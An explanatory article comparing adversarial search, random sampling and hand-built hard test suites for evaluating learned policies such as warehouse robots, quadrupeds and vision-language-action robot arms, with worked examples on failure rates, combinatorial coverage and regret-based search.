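# Adversarial search for worst-case inputs compared with hand-built hard test distributions

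## Policies, input spaces and three ways to test them

A policy is a trained system that chooses actions based on what it observes. Examples include a program that steers a robot using sensor readings, a Go program, and a language model that operates a computer. A policy learns its rules in training instead of getting them from an engineer, so nobody can find the situations where it will fail simply by reading those rules. Evaluators have to test it, and where mistakes would be serious, they want to test it on hard cases. People can design those cases themselves, or an algorithm can search for them, using the policy's results on earlier tests to choose the next one. These two approaches support different conclusions.

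### A robot and its configurations

JaxNav is a simulator in which a wheeled robot has to drive to a goal without hitting anything. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built it in *No Regrets* to compare training methods. The robot measures its distance to nearby obstacles with a laser range-finder and also receives its own speed and the direction of the goal. Its policy sets a forward speed and a turning speed ten times a second. Each run takes place on a map 11 metres square, with walls filling up to 60% of it.

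A configuration (often called a "level" in the robot-learning literature) is one complete setting of a test. In JaxNav, it consists of the walls, the starting position and the goal. The input space is the set of all configurations the test could use, which in JaxNav is every map the simulator can produce.

Some of those maps are useless as tests because walls seal off the goal and every robot fails, whatever its policy. Rutherford and colleagues therefore evaluated their policies only on maps with a path to the goal. More generally, a configuration is valid if it is possible, its correct outcome is known, and a competent policy could achieve that outcome.

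The last definition, and the one evaluators most easily forget, is the operating distribution, which is how often each configuration occurs in the use for which the policy is judged. Two warehouses might share an input space but have very different operating distributions, because one has crowded aisles every day and the other twice a year. In a simulator, the researcher picks the distribution. Outside a simulator, someone has to construct it from expert knowledge or data, as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, and the result may be wrong.

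### Four measures of one policy

A policy can fail on one run and succeed on another with the same configuration, because sensors are noisy and some policies act partly at random. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) therefore separates the configuration *x*, which the evaluator can set, from *Z*, all the randomness that the evaluator can neither set nor see. The outcome of a run is c(*x*, *Z*), which equals 1 if the policy fails and 0 if it does not.

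- Average performance is the mean score over the operating distribution, whatever the score is: successes, metres travelled, reward.
- The failure rate is the probability of failure when configurations come from the operating distribution. In symbols, p = E[c(*X*, *Z*)], where *X* is a random configuration from that distribution.
- The tail score, or CVaR (conditional value at risk), is average performance on the worst given percentage of configurations. At 100% it equals the ordinary average.
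- The worst case is the lowest performance over all valid configurations. It differs from the worst result observed, which can only be as bad or better.

If the score counts only success, average performance is one minus the failure rate, so the first two measures give the same information. They differ once a failure does more harm than a success does good. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which a single at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Any policy that crashes more than once in 100 million miles does net harm, but it could still drive a few million test miles without a crash and show an excellent average.

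Averages can hide a lot even when the consequences are less lopsided. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*. They studied policies for finding a goal in three-dimensional mazes, a task on which such policies had reached human-level average performance. An algorithm that altered the mazes to make the policies fail found surprisingly simple mazes in which the policies never reached the goal. In JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues found that policies from several training methods had similar average success over 10,000 random solvable maps. But on each policy's own worst maps, the policies trained on maps they could solve only some of the time did clearly better than most of the others.

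### An invented warehouse robot

Nobody knows the full set of configurations on which a real policy fails, so it is hard to judge how well a testing method has done. An invented case avoids this problem because we specify everything in it, including the policy's flaw.

A robot carries goods through a warehouse. Eight settings describe its situation: load, glare, battery level, floor type, speed limit, slope, crowding and aisle width. Each takes one of ten values, so the input space holds 100 million configurations, all valid and, by stipulation, equally likely in use. The robot collides exactly when load is 4, glare is 9, battery level is 2, floor type is 6 and speed limit is 7. The other three settings make no difference, so 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 configurations end in a collision, or 1 in 100,000.

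Two other invented robots work in the same warehouse. One always collides in a million of the configurations and never in the rest. The other has a 1% chance of colliding on any run, whatever the configuration.

| Robot | Average success | Failure rate | Tail score, worst 1% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always collides in 1,000 configurations | 99.999% | 0.001% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Always collides in 1 million configurations | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
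| Collides in 1% of runs everywhere | 99% | 1% | 99% | 99% |

The second and third robots have the same average success, and the first and second have the same worst case. A buyer who considered only the worst case would choose the third robot, even though it collides a thousand times as often as the first. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) remarks that evaluating policies only by their worst-case return can be overly conservative in less critical settings, and this example is one way to see why. The first robot is plainly the best of the three if a collision means a dented box. But if a collision could kill someone, even the first robot's record may be unacceptable, and the evaluator will want to know about those 1,000 configurations.

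The tail score lies between the average and the worst case, and its position depends on the percentage chosen. For the first robot, the worst 1% is a million configurations, of which 1,000 end in a collision, so the tail score is 99.9%. If the tail is narrowed to the worst 0.001%, it contains only those 1,000 collisions and the score is zero.

To measure a tail score, Rutherford and colleagues draw 10,000 solvable maps, run the policy ten times on each, and select a given percentage with the worst results. They then run the policy again on those maps and report only the new results. The third robot shows why the second round matters. With ten runs per configuration, some configurations will have one or two collisions by bad luck, so the robot appears to succeed only about 86% of the time on the worst 1%. Fresh runs bring the figure back to the true 99%. The second round cannot correct for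 a sample that missed the problem, however. A sample of 10,000 configurations would usually include none of those where the first robot collides, so its measured tail score would be 100%.

The failure rate also depends on the warehouse as much as on the robot. Suppose the building has large west-facing windows, so that glare 9 occurs in half of all runs instead of a tenth, with the other settings as before. The first robot's failure rate rises fivefold, to 1 in 20,000, although the robot and its worst case have not changed.

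### Three ways of choosing tests

Exhaustive testing would show everything about how the first robot behaves, but it would take 100 million runs, which is infeasible on real machines. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran 2,331 trials on physical robots across three tasks, and they call full evaluation over every combination of factors intractable. Evaluators therefore have to choose which combinations to test.

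An evaluator who wants to know how often a policy fails can draw configurations at random from the operating distribution, run the policy on them and count the failures. This requires no theory about what is difficult, and on average the count gives the right failure rate. But random testing is slow to find rare failures. Uesato and colleagues tested policies that keep a simulated humanoid standing, with starting poses as the configurations, and the median policy fell once in about 110,000 episodes. Finding one fall through random draws took, on average, more than a third as many episodes as training the policy had.

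Random testing is also undefined until its input distribution is specified. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, tested three robot-arm policies that act on camera images and a written instruction. Their configurations have 25 dimensions, covering object positions, camera pose, lighting and colours. Sampling close to the default settings produced hundreds of environments in which the policies sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded. Sampling uniformly over the whole permitted range produced none for the weakest policy in 3,200 runs, because that policy failed so consistently. Both procedures are random testing, but neither distribution came from a record of how people use robot arms, so a failure rate under either one would be a poor guide to how often the policies would fail in a kitchen.

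The second option is a hand-built hard test, a fixed set or distribution of configurations that people designed to be difficult. It suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a policy copes with difficulties that people already recognise. Because the set stays fixed, teams can compare scores on it years apart. When a policy fails on a map designed for a particular purpose, that purpose usually suggests what went wrong. The weakness is the choice of cases. Rutherford and colleagues call hand-designed maps arbitrary, and their results on Minigrid, a simpler maze simulator, give this criticism some support. Most training methods scored about the same on the hand-designed mazes, but the tail score on random solvable mazes separated them. Liao and colleagues raise a similar concern about physical robots, where trials are slow and narrow test suites can miss critical failures.

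The third way to test a policy is adversarial search, in which an automated procedure (the searcher) uses the policy's results so far to choose the next configuration, with the aim of making the policy fail. The evaluator wants to know whether any valid configuration defeats this particular policy, and if so, which one. Corso and colleagues call this task falsification and distinguish it from two others that people often confuse with it. One is finding the most likely failure, which is the failing configuration with the highest probability under the operating distribution. The other is estimating the failure rate. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also treats falsification and estimating failure probability as separate techniques.

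The separation matters because a searcher is designed to concentrate its runs where failure looks likely. If 40% of its runs end in failure, the failure rate in use could still be one in a million. A successful search can also miss other weaknesses in the policy. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

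The three ways of testing can give very different failure rates for the same policy. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, another policy for robot arms, on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household-style tasks that people designed. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time on the original tasks, 56% when the objects were rotated at random, and 83% when a search algorithm selected the rotations. Each rate applies only to the inputs tested, so none is OpenVLA's overall failure rate. The first is for a hand-built benchmark that is not especially hard. The second would apply to a home where objects lie at random angles. The third comes closest to the worst case, but the search could turn objects to any orientation, including a cup on its side, and some of those orientations might make even a competent policy fail.

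The 2026 figures from Zhao and colleagues call for similar caution. Their three policies succeeded on 96% to 98% of runs in the default tasks, but on only 28% to 55% in environments from a search that simply maximised failure. However, the researchers kept an environment for the test set only if the policy had both failed and succeeded there at least once in four runs. A policy that has trouble in half of all environments could therefore get the same score as one that has trouble in one in a thousand. The low scores show that a policy can be near-perfect on the default tasks and still have many failures nearby, but they do not measure how common those failures would be in use.

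A failure is stronger evidence than any number of clean runs. One collision at load 4, glare 9, battery 2, floor type 6 and speed limit 7 proves that the warehouse robot can collide, and anyone who doubts it can run that configuration again. After many clean runs, the robot may still collide in a configuration that nobody tried. According to Corso and colleagues, confidence in a system's safety grows as further sampling finds no failure, but proving that no failure exists requires formal verification, which reasons mathematically about everything the system could do and often doesn't work for large systems.

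## What hand-built hard tests cover and leave out

Suppose a designer writes a hard test for the first warehouse robot without knowing its flaw. Heavy loads, steep slopes and crowded aisles make the work difficult for a human driver, so the designer sets load, slope and crowding to their top two values and leaves the other five settings at ordinary defaults. The test covers 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 100 million configurations. The robot passes all eight because it collides only when the load is 4.

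Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help. If the designer lets glare, battery level, floor type, speed limit and aisle width take every value, the test grows to 8 × 100,000 = 800,000 configurations, or 0.8% of the input space, and still contains no collisions. These tests miss the failure because the designer assumed that a robot able to carry the heaviest loads could also carry a medium one. That assumption is sensible for a person or a forklift, but a learned policy may have had very little training with medium loads under strong glare.

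### Defaults and human ideas of difficulty

A hand-built test can miss failures caused by conditions it holds fixed, however hard its tasks are. LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household-style tasks, has 40 tasks with 50 starting arrangements each, and several policies succeed on about 95% of them. But the main camera never moves, and the lighting and the arm's starting pose stay at or near their defaults. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied these and four other factors while keeping the tasks the same. The success rate of one policy, π0, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. Another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 97.1% to 59.7% and 37.2%, respectively. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is debatable for a camera that can end up twice as far from the scene.

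Choosing which factors to vary is difficult because different changes are hard for different policies. A designer who ranks changes by how hard they look to a person will get the order wrong for at least some policies. π0 succeeded 70.4% of the time when objects moved or extra objects appeared, far more often than when its arm started in a new pose. UniVLA, which had about the same original score, did better with the new pose (50.3%) than with the object changes (34.3%). Equipment explains some of the differences between policies. When the main camera moved, a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera succeeded only 16.8% of the time, while the version with one succeeded 59.7% of the time.

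A policy can also pass a hard test for a bad reason. Fei and colleagues were surprised to find that rewording the instructions reduced performance comparatively little. So they deleted the instruction, and on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before. When they kept the scene but asked for a different object, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object. The policy had coped with new wording largely because its actions depended so little on the words, so a designer who ran only the rewording test would have wrongly counted the result as a strength.

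Besides choosing the factors, the designer decides how severe each difficulty is, and the score can depend on that choice. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes a method that turns ordinary traffic scenes into dangerous ones. Two learned driving planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often on the dangerous versions than on the original scenes. But on 64 cases in which the car in front brakes, increasing a single severity constant raised one planner's failure rate from 13% to 42%.

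### Counting combinations

Share of the input space is a crude way to measure a test set, since any set small enough to run on a real robot is a tiny fraction of 100 million inputs. Software engineers use a finer measure called combinatorial coverage, and *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies it to machine learning. A *t*-way value combination assigns one value to each of *t* settings. The *t*-way coverage of a test set is the proportion of valid *t*-way combinations that appear in at least one of its tests. With *t* = 2, "glare 9 with floor type 6" is one combination, and a single test with both values covers it.

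The warehouse has eight settings, which form 28 pairs. Each pair of settings has 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of values, so there are 2,800 pairs of values to cover. The designer's eight tests contain:

- 12 pairs in which both settings vary (3 pairs of settings, 4 pairs of values each)
- 30 pairs in which one setting varies and the other is at its default (15 pairs of settings, 2 each)
- 10 pairs in which both are at their defaults (10 pairs of settings, 1 each)

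That makes 52 of 2,800, or 1.9%. Freeing the other five settings raises the count to 12 + 300 + 1,000 = 1,312, or 46.9%, but requires 800,000 runs.

Much smaller sets do better. Starting from the default and changing one setting at a time takes 73 tests and covers 19% of the pairs of setting values, while 121 tests are enough to cover them all. To build the set of 121, the designer runs one test for each (*x*, *y*), with *x* and *y* each going from 0 to 10, and gives setting number *k* the remainder when *x* + *ky* is divided by 11. For any two settings, every pair of remainders then comes up exactly once. Each setting has only ten values, so the designer can replace the eleventh remainder with any of the ten without losing a pair.

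| Test set | Configurations | Pairs of values covered | Contains a collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load, slope and crowding at top two values, others at default | 8 | 52 (1.9%) | No |
| Default, plus every change of one setting | 73 | 532 (19%) | No, if the default is far from the flaw |
| Full pairwise set | 121 | 2,800 (100%) | Almost certainly not |
| Load, slope and crowding at top two values, others free | 800,000 | 1,312 (46.9%) | No |

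The set in the third row can contain every pair of values and still miss the collision, because the robot's flaw needs five particular values at once. Similarly, with three on/off switches, the four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 include all four joint positions of any two switches, but none has all three switches on. Load, glare, battery level, floor type and speed limit have 100,000 joint values. Each test contains one of these, so 121 tests contain at most 121. If the designer numbers the values in a random order, the chance that the set includes the combination that causes the collision is at most about 0.12%.

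Pairwise coverage would certainly catch a flaw that depended on only two settings. Guaranteeing that tests catch the actual flaw requires five-way coverage, which takes at least 100,000 tests. Random draws from this warehouse's operating distribution also take 100,000 runs on average to produce a collision, so systematic coverage guarantees finding the flaw here but doesn't reduce the number of tests.

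The coverage of test suites for real systems also declines as *t* grows. *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports the coverage of suites that engineers wrote by conventional methods. A spacecraft control suite covered 94% of pairs but 53.6% of five-way combinations. A train control suite covered 83% of pairs, 55% of triples and 10% of six-way combinations. Six data analytics suites covered between 12% and 65% of pairs.

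The spacecraft suite had 7,489 tests of a system with 82 variables, most of them on/off. If all their combinations are possible, the system has about 2 × 10²⁵ configurations, and the suite covers practically none of them. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, also reports a stricter measure, the share of variable pairs for which every combination of values appears in some test. The suite's share is 82%. The eight warehouse tests score zero on this measure because they don't cover all 100 possible combinations of values for any pair of settings.

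### Whether a few factors are enough

Engineers who test only pairs or triples of factors are relying on experience with ordinary software, where most failures have resulted from a combination of only a few factors. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Tool* (2012), a failure could depend on every parameter at once, but data on past failures suggest it will probably involve only a fairly small number. It is less clear that this pattern holds for learned policies.

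Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, running 2,000 trials for each condition. Their statistic compares the success rate under both changes with the rate expected if each change lowered it independently. For example, if a policy succeeds 95% of the time normally, 60% with a moved camera and 40% with a new arm pose, independence predicts 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.95, or about 25%, with both. The measured rates for pairs were consistently lower than independence predicted, so testing each change alone made the model look more robust than it was.

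Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, went further by tracking results on individual configurations. They tested each policy on 400 LIBERO configurations under six kinds of change, first separately and then all together with the same values. The changes were to camera, lighting, arm pose, image quality, the accuracy of the arm's movements, and wording. The combined test can give two results that no one would expect from the separate tests. In an emergent failure, the policy succeeds under each change alone but fails under all six. In a compensated success, it fails under at least one change alone but succeeds under all six.

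These two effects push the overall success rate in opposite directions, so an evaluator who looks only at the rate can miss both. If outcomes change in one direction for 60 of the 400 configurations and in the other direction for 56, 29% of outcomes change but the rate moves by only one percentage point. Sawada and Kasahara found a case about as extreme, in which 29.0% of outcomes changed with no detectable difference between the two effects. Across six policies and three levels of severity, the largest share of changed outcomes was 34.5%.

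Some of these changes in outcome could be luck, because some of the policies act partly at random. Sawada and Kasahara reran those policies and got nearly the same rates, but luck would produce stable rates too. Their most striking figure is for a policy called VLA-JEPA under mild changes, where 75% of its failures in the combined condition were on configurations that it had passed under every change alone. But a policy that failed 5% of all its runs at random would show almost the same figure, since it would pass six separate runs 74% of the time. The evidence is strongest for policies that always do the same thing in the same situation. It also doesn't show how many of the six changes a given emergent failure needs. If most need only two, pairwise tests would still catch most of them.

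Continuous settings such as brightness, distance and speed have no natural list of values, so someone has to choose a finite set of values for each before measuring coverage, as *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) points out. A policy can then fail between two of the chosen values even when coverage is 100%. High coverage is still worth having, and measuring it shows which combinations nobody has tried, but it doesn't give the probability that the policy is safe.

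### Hand-built sets against random samples

Coverage shows what a test set leaves out. To learn whether the omission would change anyone's conclusions, researchers have to evaluate the same policies in two ways and compare the results.

In 2024, Rutherford and colleagues compared ways to choose the mazes on which a policy trains. The simplest method uses random mazes, while others return to mazes on which the policy seems to have fallen well short of the best possible result, or make small edits to such mazes. The researchers' own method picks mazes that the policy solves sometimes but not always. Most of the methods tied on Minigrid's hand-designed mazes, which earlier papers had also used, but the researchers' method was clearly ahead on the worst few percent of 10,000 random solvable mazes. Testing only on the hand-designed mazes would have suggested that the choice of training method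 hardly mattered.

The random mazes also depended on a human choice, the number of walls. When Rutherford and colleagues allowed at most 30 walls instead of 60, the methods performed very similarly on the worst mazes too. In the single-robot version of JaxNav, the results of the two evaluations differed less. The researchers' method led on both, and the only one to match it on both was an idealised method that trained only on solvable maps and prioritised those with the highest failure rates.

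The evaluation that Rutherford and colleagues call adversarial only samples the tail of a distribution, without using results to choose the next maze. An algorithm that used each result to guide its search might find much worse mazes. The comparison therefore shows what hand-designed mazes miss relative to a large random sample, and they could miss more relative to a search.

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, again used both kinds of evaluation. On Minigrid, one of its training methods was far ahead of the rest on the worst random mazes but had a much smaller lead on a fixed set of holdout mazes. In two more complex environments, XLand-Minigrid and a survival game called Craftax, the two evaluations roughly agreed. The agreement on Craftax is weak evidence for hand-built tests, because the evaluation levels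 came from the same distribution as the random training levels.

The largest comparison so far had different results. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) trained policies for five four-legged robots under 14 curricula (rules for choosing the training terrain), with five runs per robot and curriculum, 350 in all. They tested every policy on 2,048 random terrains, each a mild mixture of slopes, steps, bumps, gaps and blocks. They also used a structured suite of seven terrain families, each at four strengths: stairs up, stairs down, slopes up, slopes down, trenches, waves and blocks. On three of the five robots, the curriculum that did best on random terrain did not do best on the suite.

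| Robot | Curriculum | Success on random terrain | Success on structured suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 | ACCEL-LP | **64.0%** | 40.4% |
| Go1 | Terrain-CL | 62.3% | **45.8%** |
| Go2 | Terrain-CL | **34.1%** | 27.7% |
| Go2 | ACCEL | 27.8% | **33.4%** |
| Barkour | Terrain-CL | **60.1%** | 42.8% |
| Barkour | SFL | 31.1% | **45.2%** |

Terrain-CL moves the robot to a harder version of a terrain once the robot succeeds in at least half of its attempts. ACCEL edits terrains that have been useful in training, and ACCEL-LP does the same but prioritizes terrains on which the robot is improving. SFL adapts the method from Rutherford and colleagues.

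The changes of leader matter a little less than they seem to. On Go1 and Barkour, Terrain-CL was either first or statistically indistinguishable from first on both tests, so it would have been a good choice based on either one. On the other two robots, the same curriculum led both tests. There is stronger evidence further down the rankings that the tests order methods differently. On Barkour, SFL was ninth of 14 on random terrain and first on the suite. On Go1, a curriculum that used easy random terrain was within a point of Terrain-CL on random terrain but 7.2 points behind it on the suite.

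Gilewicz and colleagues also computed a tail score, the average success on the worst quarter of the random terrains. For all but one robot, the best group of curricula by tail score was the same as the best group by average success, or a subset of it. So the tail of a random sample would not have shown what the structured suite did. In Minigrid, by contrast, the hand-designed set failed to separate the policies. Whether random or hand-designed tests are more informative seems to depend on what the generator produces and what the designer thought of, so an evaluator who can run both should. None of these three studies ran an optimising search against the finished policies, so they don't establish how a good hand-built set compares with such a search.

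### What hand-built tests are good for

People who write a test can usually say what ought to happen in it. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues applied this to a program that plays a strategy game by predicting future states. They let AI researchers write rules that the program's predictions should never break. For example, a base's health cannot increase, troops of a given type cannot appear unless a building exists to produce them, and swapping the top and bottom halves of the map should swap the prediction. These rules exposed previously unknown flaws. A rule also covers much more than a single test, since a computer can check it against every prediction in a collection of recorded games. However, the study was small, and the method requires a program whose internal predictions people can read.

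When test cases are generated automatically, it is harder to guarantee that each one has a right answer. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) presents 8,000 cases in which something changes while a robot is working, such as the target moving or an obstacle appearing. Software confirms that each scene is stable and that the robot can see what it needs to. But these checks do not show that a robot could still complete the task after the change, and the human audit of feasibility is unfinished. A policy may therefore fail a case because the task had become impossible.

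Hand-built tests can have this problem too. In the quadruped suite, the right outcome is obviously for the robot to cross the terrain without falling, but it may not be achievable. The policies cannot see the ground ahead. On Go2 and Spot, no curriculum produced a policy that could reliably cross even the narrowest gap in a separate test, and the suite's trenches are 5 to 20 cm wide. Better training might get those robots across, or the task might be impossible for them. A designer can claim to know the right answer only after another policy or a person with a remote control has shown that success is possible.

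Knowing what a test case was designed to test also helps people interpret a failure. *AMaze* (Godin-Dubois, Miras and Kononova, 2024) presents a maze generator built on this principle. Signs at the junctions point the way to the goal. The experimenter can add lures, which tell the policy to turn back or walk into a wall, and traps, which replace a correct sign with one that leads to a dead end. If a policy handles lures but not traps, the experimenter learns that it can reject instructions that are obviously wrong but not ones that only turn out to be wrong later. When a policy fails in a maze of random walls, there is no designed purpose to help explain the failure. A test's intended purpose can also mislead, as it did with the reworded LIBERO instructions, so it is best to treat the explanation it suggests as a hypothesis and check it with a follow-up test.

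Adversarial search makes it harder to compare one version of a policy with the next, because it gives each policy its own set of configurations. A lower failure count for the new version might mean only that the search was worse at finding failures. LIBERO-Plus avoids this problem by using the same cases for every policy. On its changed-lighting tasks, the ten policies that Fei and colleagues tested in 2025 scored about 5 to 68 points lower than on the original tasks. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports losses on these tasks of 1.6 points for a new policy, w²VLA, and 0.8 for another, π0.5. w²VLA still does poorly when objects are in new positions.

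Teams can train for a fixed test. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with the same kinds of change as in the benchmark. Its score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new arm pose. A rising score on a published test is therefore good evidence that a policy now handles those particular changes, but much weaker evidence that it has become robust in general. A private set of cases, or a fresh draw from the same design, would help distinguish the two.

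The simplest argument for hand-built tests is that they check for known hazards. Once someone has recorded the warehouse robot's collision, checking the next version for it takes one run. Even a team with an excellent search algorithm would be negligent to leave this case out, because a search that starts from scratch might not find it again. But passing the test proves little about neighbouring configurations, since retraining could remove the collision at glare 9 and introduce one at glare 8.

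Finally, some ordinary situations are nearly impossible to generate at random, such as the long, straight corridors that make up most of many warehouses. Suppose each square on an 11 by 11 map is a wall with probability one half. A straight corridor ten squares long, with an unbroken wall on either side, requires 30 particular squares to be correctly set as wall or open, which happens about once in a billion maps. Such a corridor could fit in 36 places, so roughly one map in 30 million contains one. A person can draw one in a few seconds, but a random sample of 10,000 maps will almost never include one.

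Other situations lie outside the generator's range, so no amount of sampling or searching will reach them. *SPHINX* (2026) criticizes automated failure search for driving systems for finding failures only within a space that people designed by hand. In the quadruped benchmark, for example, the generator produces gaps up to 6 cm wide and upward steps up to 5 cm high, with lengths scaled to the size of the robot. The hand-built suite includes trenches 10, 15 and 20 cm wide and upward steps of 6 and 8 cm, which a search over the generator's settings cannot produce.

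## Setting the rules of the search and checking what it returns

The evaluator sets the rules of the search before the first run, such as the quadruped generator's cap on the width of gaps. These rules determine which factors the searcher may vary, whether unlikely combinations count, what makes a configuration valid, and what score the searcher tries to raise or lower. If they are badly chosen, the search usually still returns plenty of failures, but most of them turn out to be impossible tasks or quirks of the simulator.

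### Factors, ranges and the operating distribution

If the evaluator of the first warehouse robot holds glare at its default, no searcher will find the collision. Letting one more setting vary multiplies the number of configurations by ten, but a searcher doesn't have to try them all, so leaving a setting out is usually a worse mistake than including an unnecessary one.

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, measured how many more failures a search can find when it varies more factors. They tested two learned highway-driving policies in a simple simulator, with a second car as the adversary. In the first stage, the second car learned by trial and error to cause collisions by changing lanes, speeding up or slowing down. Both cars always started at 25 metres per second, facing straight ahead. In the second stage, they replayed the moves that had caused collisions while another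 algorithm varied the starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds. With the same total budget, the two stages together found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the first stage alone.

The evaluator also decides whether the search must take the operating distribution into account. A search for the most likely failure must, so it needs a model of that distribution. These models are least reliable for rare combinations, which have few or no examples in the data. If the warehouse's records contain no run with load 4 and glare 9, a model may give the pair a probability near zero, and a search guided by the model will miss the collision. It is usually safer to search all valid configurations and estimate the probability of each failure afterwards. If this finds only odd cases, the evaluator can limit the search to recognised situations, as Humeniuk and colleagues did with four manoeuvres from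 ISO 34502, a standard for testing automated vehicles on highways.

### Impossible tasks and regret

Of the three conditions for a valid configuration, being possible is the easiest to enforce. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for roads on which lane-keeping systems leave their lane. When a random change made a road cross itself, leave the map or bend too sharply, their program replaced it with a new road. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) instead repaired configurations after each change, for example when searching for car parks where a parking policy fails.

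It is harder to ensure that a competent policy could succeed. The most obvious search objective is to minimise the policy's return (the total reward it collects in a run), and in a maze the surest way to do this is to wall off the goal. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained an algorithm to place the start, goal and obstacles so that a policy scored badly, and it produced mazes with unreachable goals. They saw the same problem with a simulated one-legged robot whose joints the adversary could twist. The adversary's strength rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 rounds of training. Once it reached full strength, it kept the robot's reward at zero, which shows only that the robot was overpowered.

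Regret avoids this by comparing the policy with the best that any policy could do on the same configuration. For a policy π and a configuration *x*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define it as

regret(π, *x*) = max over π′ of V(π′, *x*) − V(π, *x*),

where V is the average return and π′ ranges over all policies. Three invented mazes show the difference.

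| Maze | Policy's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long route, little reward for anyone | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary maze in which the policy gets lost | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

A search that minimises return selects the blocked maze or, if the evaluator removes blocked mazes, the long route, where the policy does nearly as well as possible. A search that maximises regret selects the maze in which the policy gets lost. The two objectives agree when every valid configuration has the same best possible return. If the evaluator counts only successes, this is true of all solvable configurations. An evaluator who can also check solvability exactly, as with a path-finding program in a maze, can therefore minimise return over those configurations without computing regret.

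Regret is also useful for exposing a policy that has learned the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a simulated mouse that trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner and ignore the cheese, which would hardly lower its average performance. But if a searcher puts the cheese elsewhere, this policy gets almost no reward where a good one would get full reward, so its regret is high. The researchers assume, though, that the reward is reliable in these rare mazes. If a programming error rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, the wrong policy would have no regret.

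### Estimating regret with a second policy

Nobody knows the best possible return in most tasks, so researchers have to estimate it. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), uses a second policy as the benchmark. An adversary builds a configuration, and the policy of interest (the protagonist) and the second policy (the antagonist) each attempt it several times. The antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return gives an estimate of regret, which is how far the protagonist falls short of the best possible return. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this estimate, while the protagonist learns to reduce it. In a maze with no path to the goal, all the returns are zero, so the adversary gains nothing by building one.

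PAIRED is a training method, but an evaluator could use it for testing by freezing the protagonist and training only the adversary and the antagonist. If the reward includes a bonus for speed, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest task that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. This is useful for testing because a policy's failure on an easy task is simpler to interpret than a failure on a complicated one, and harder to dismiss.

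The regret estimate is accurate only if the antagonist's return is close to the best possible. Suppose the best possible return in a maze is 0.9, but the antagonist and the protagonist get lost in the same place and both score 0.2. The estimated regret is then 0 instead of 0.7, so the searcher moves on to other mazes. This is a real risk when both policies learn from the same data with the same algorithm, since they may well fail in the same mazes.

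Luck can also make the estimate too high. If chance alone decides the outcome of a configuration and every policy succeeds half the time, the true regret is 0. But an antagonist that makes four attempts succeeds at least once with probability 15/16, so its best return averages about 0.94. The protagonist averages 0.5, so the estimated regret is about 0.44. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that errors in estimating regret can steer a generator towards tasks on which the policy does badly only because of randomness.

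Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, found two further problems. The adversary has to set more than 169 parameters to build a maze before it receives any feedback, and it often settles on a narrow range of designs. In a car-racing task, the protagonist fell behind early and never caught up. The adversary then kept building simple tracks, because the antagonist drove them well and the protagonist didn't. After 5 million steps of training, the protagonist still couldn't drive on round tracks. This is very harmful in training but less so in testing, since a policy that fails on a round track has a flaw that the evaluator should know about. However, the search may then return only round tracks.

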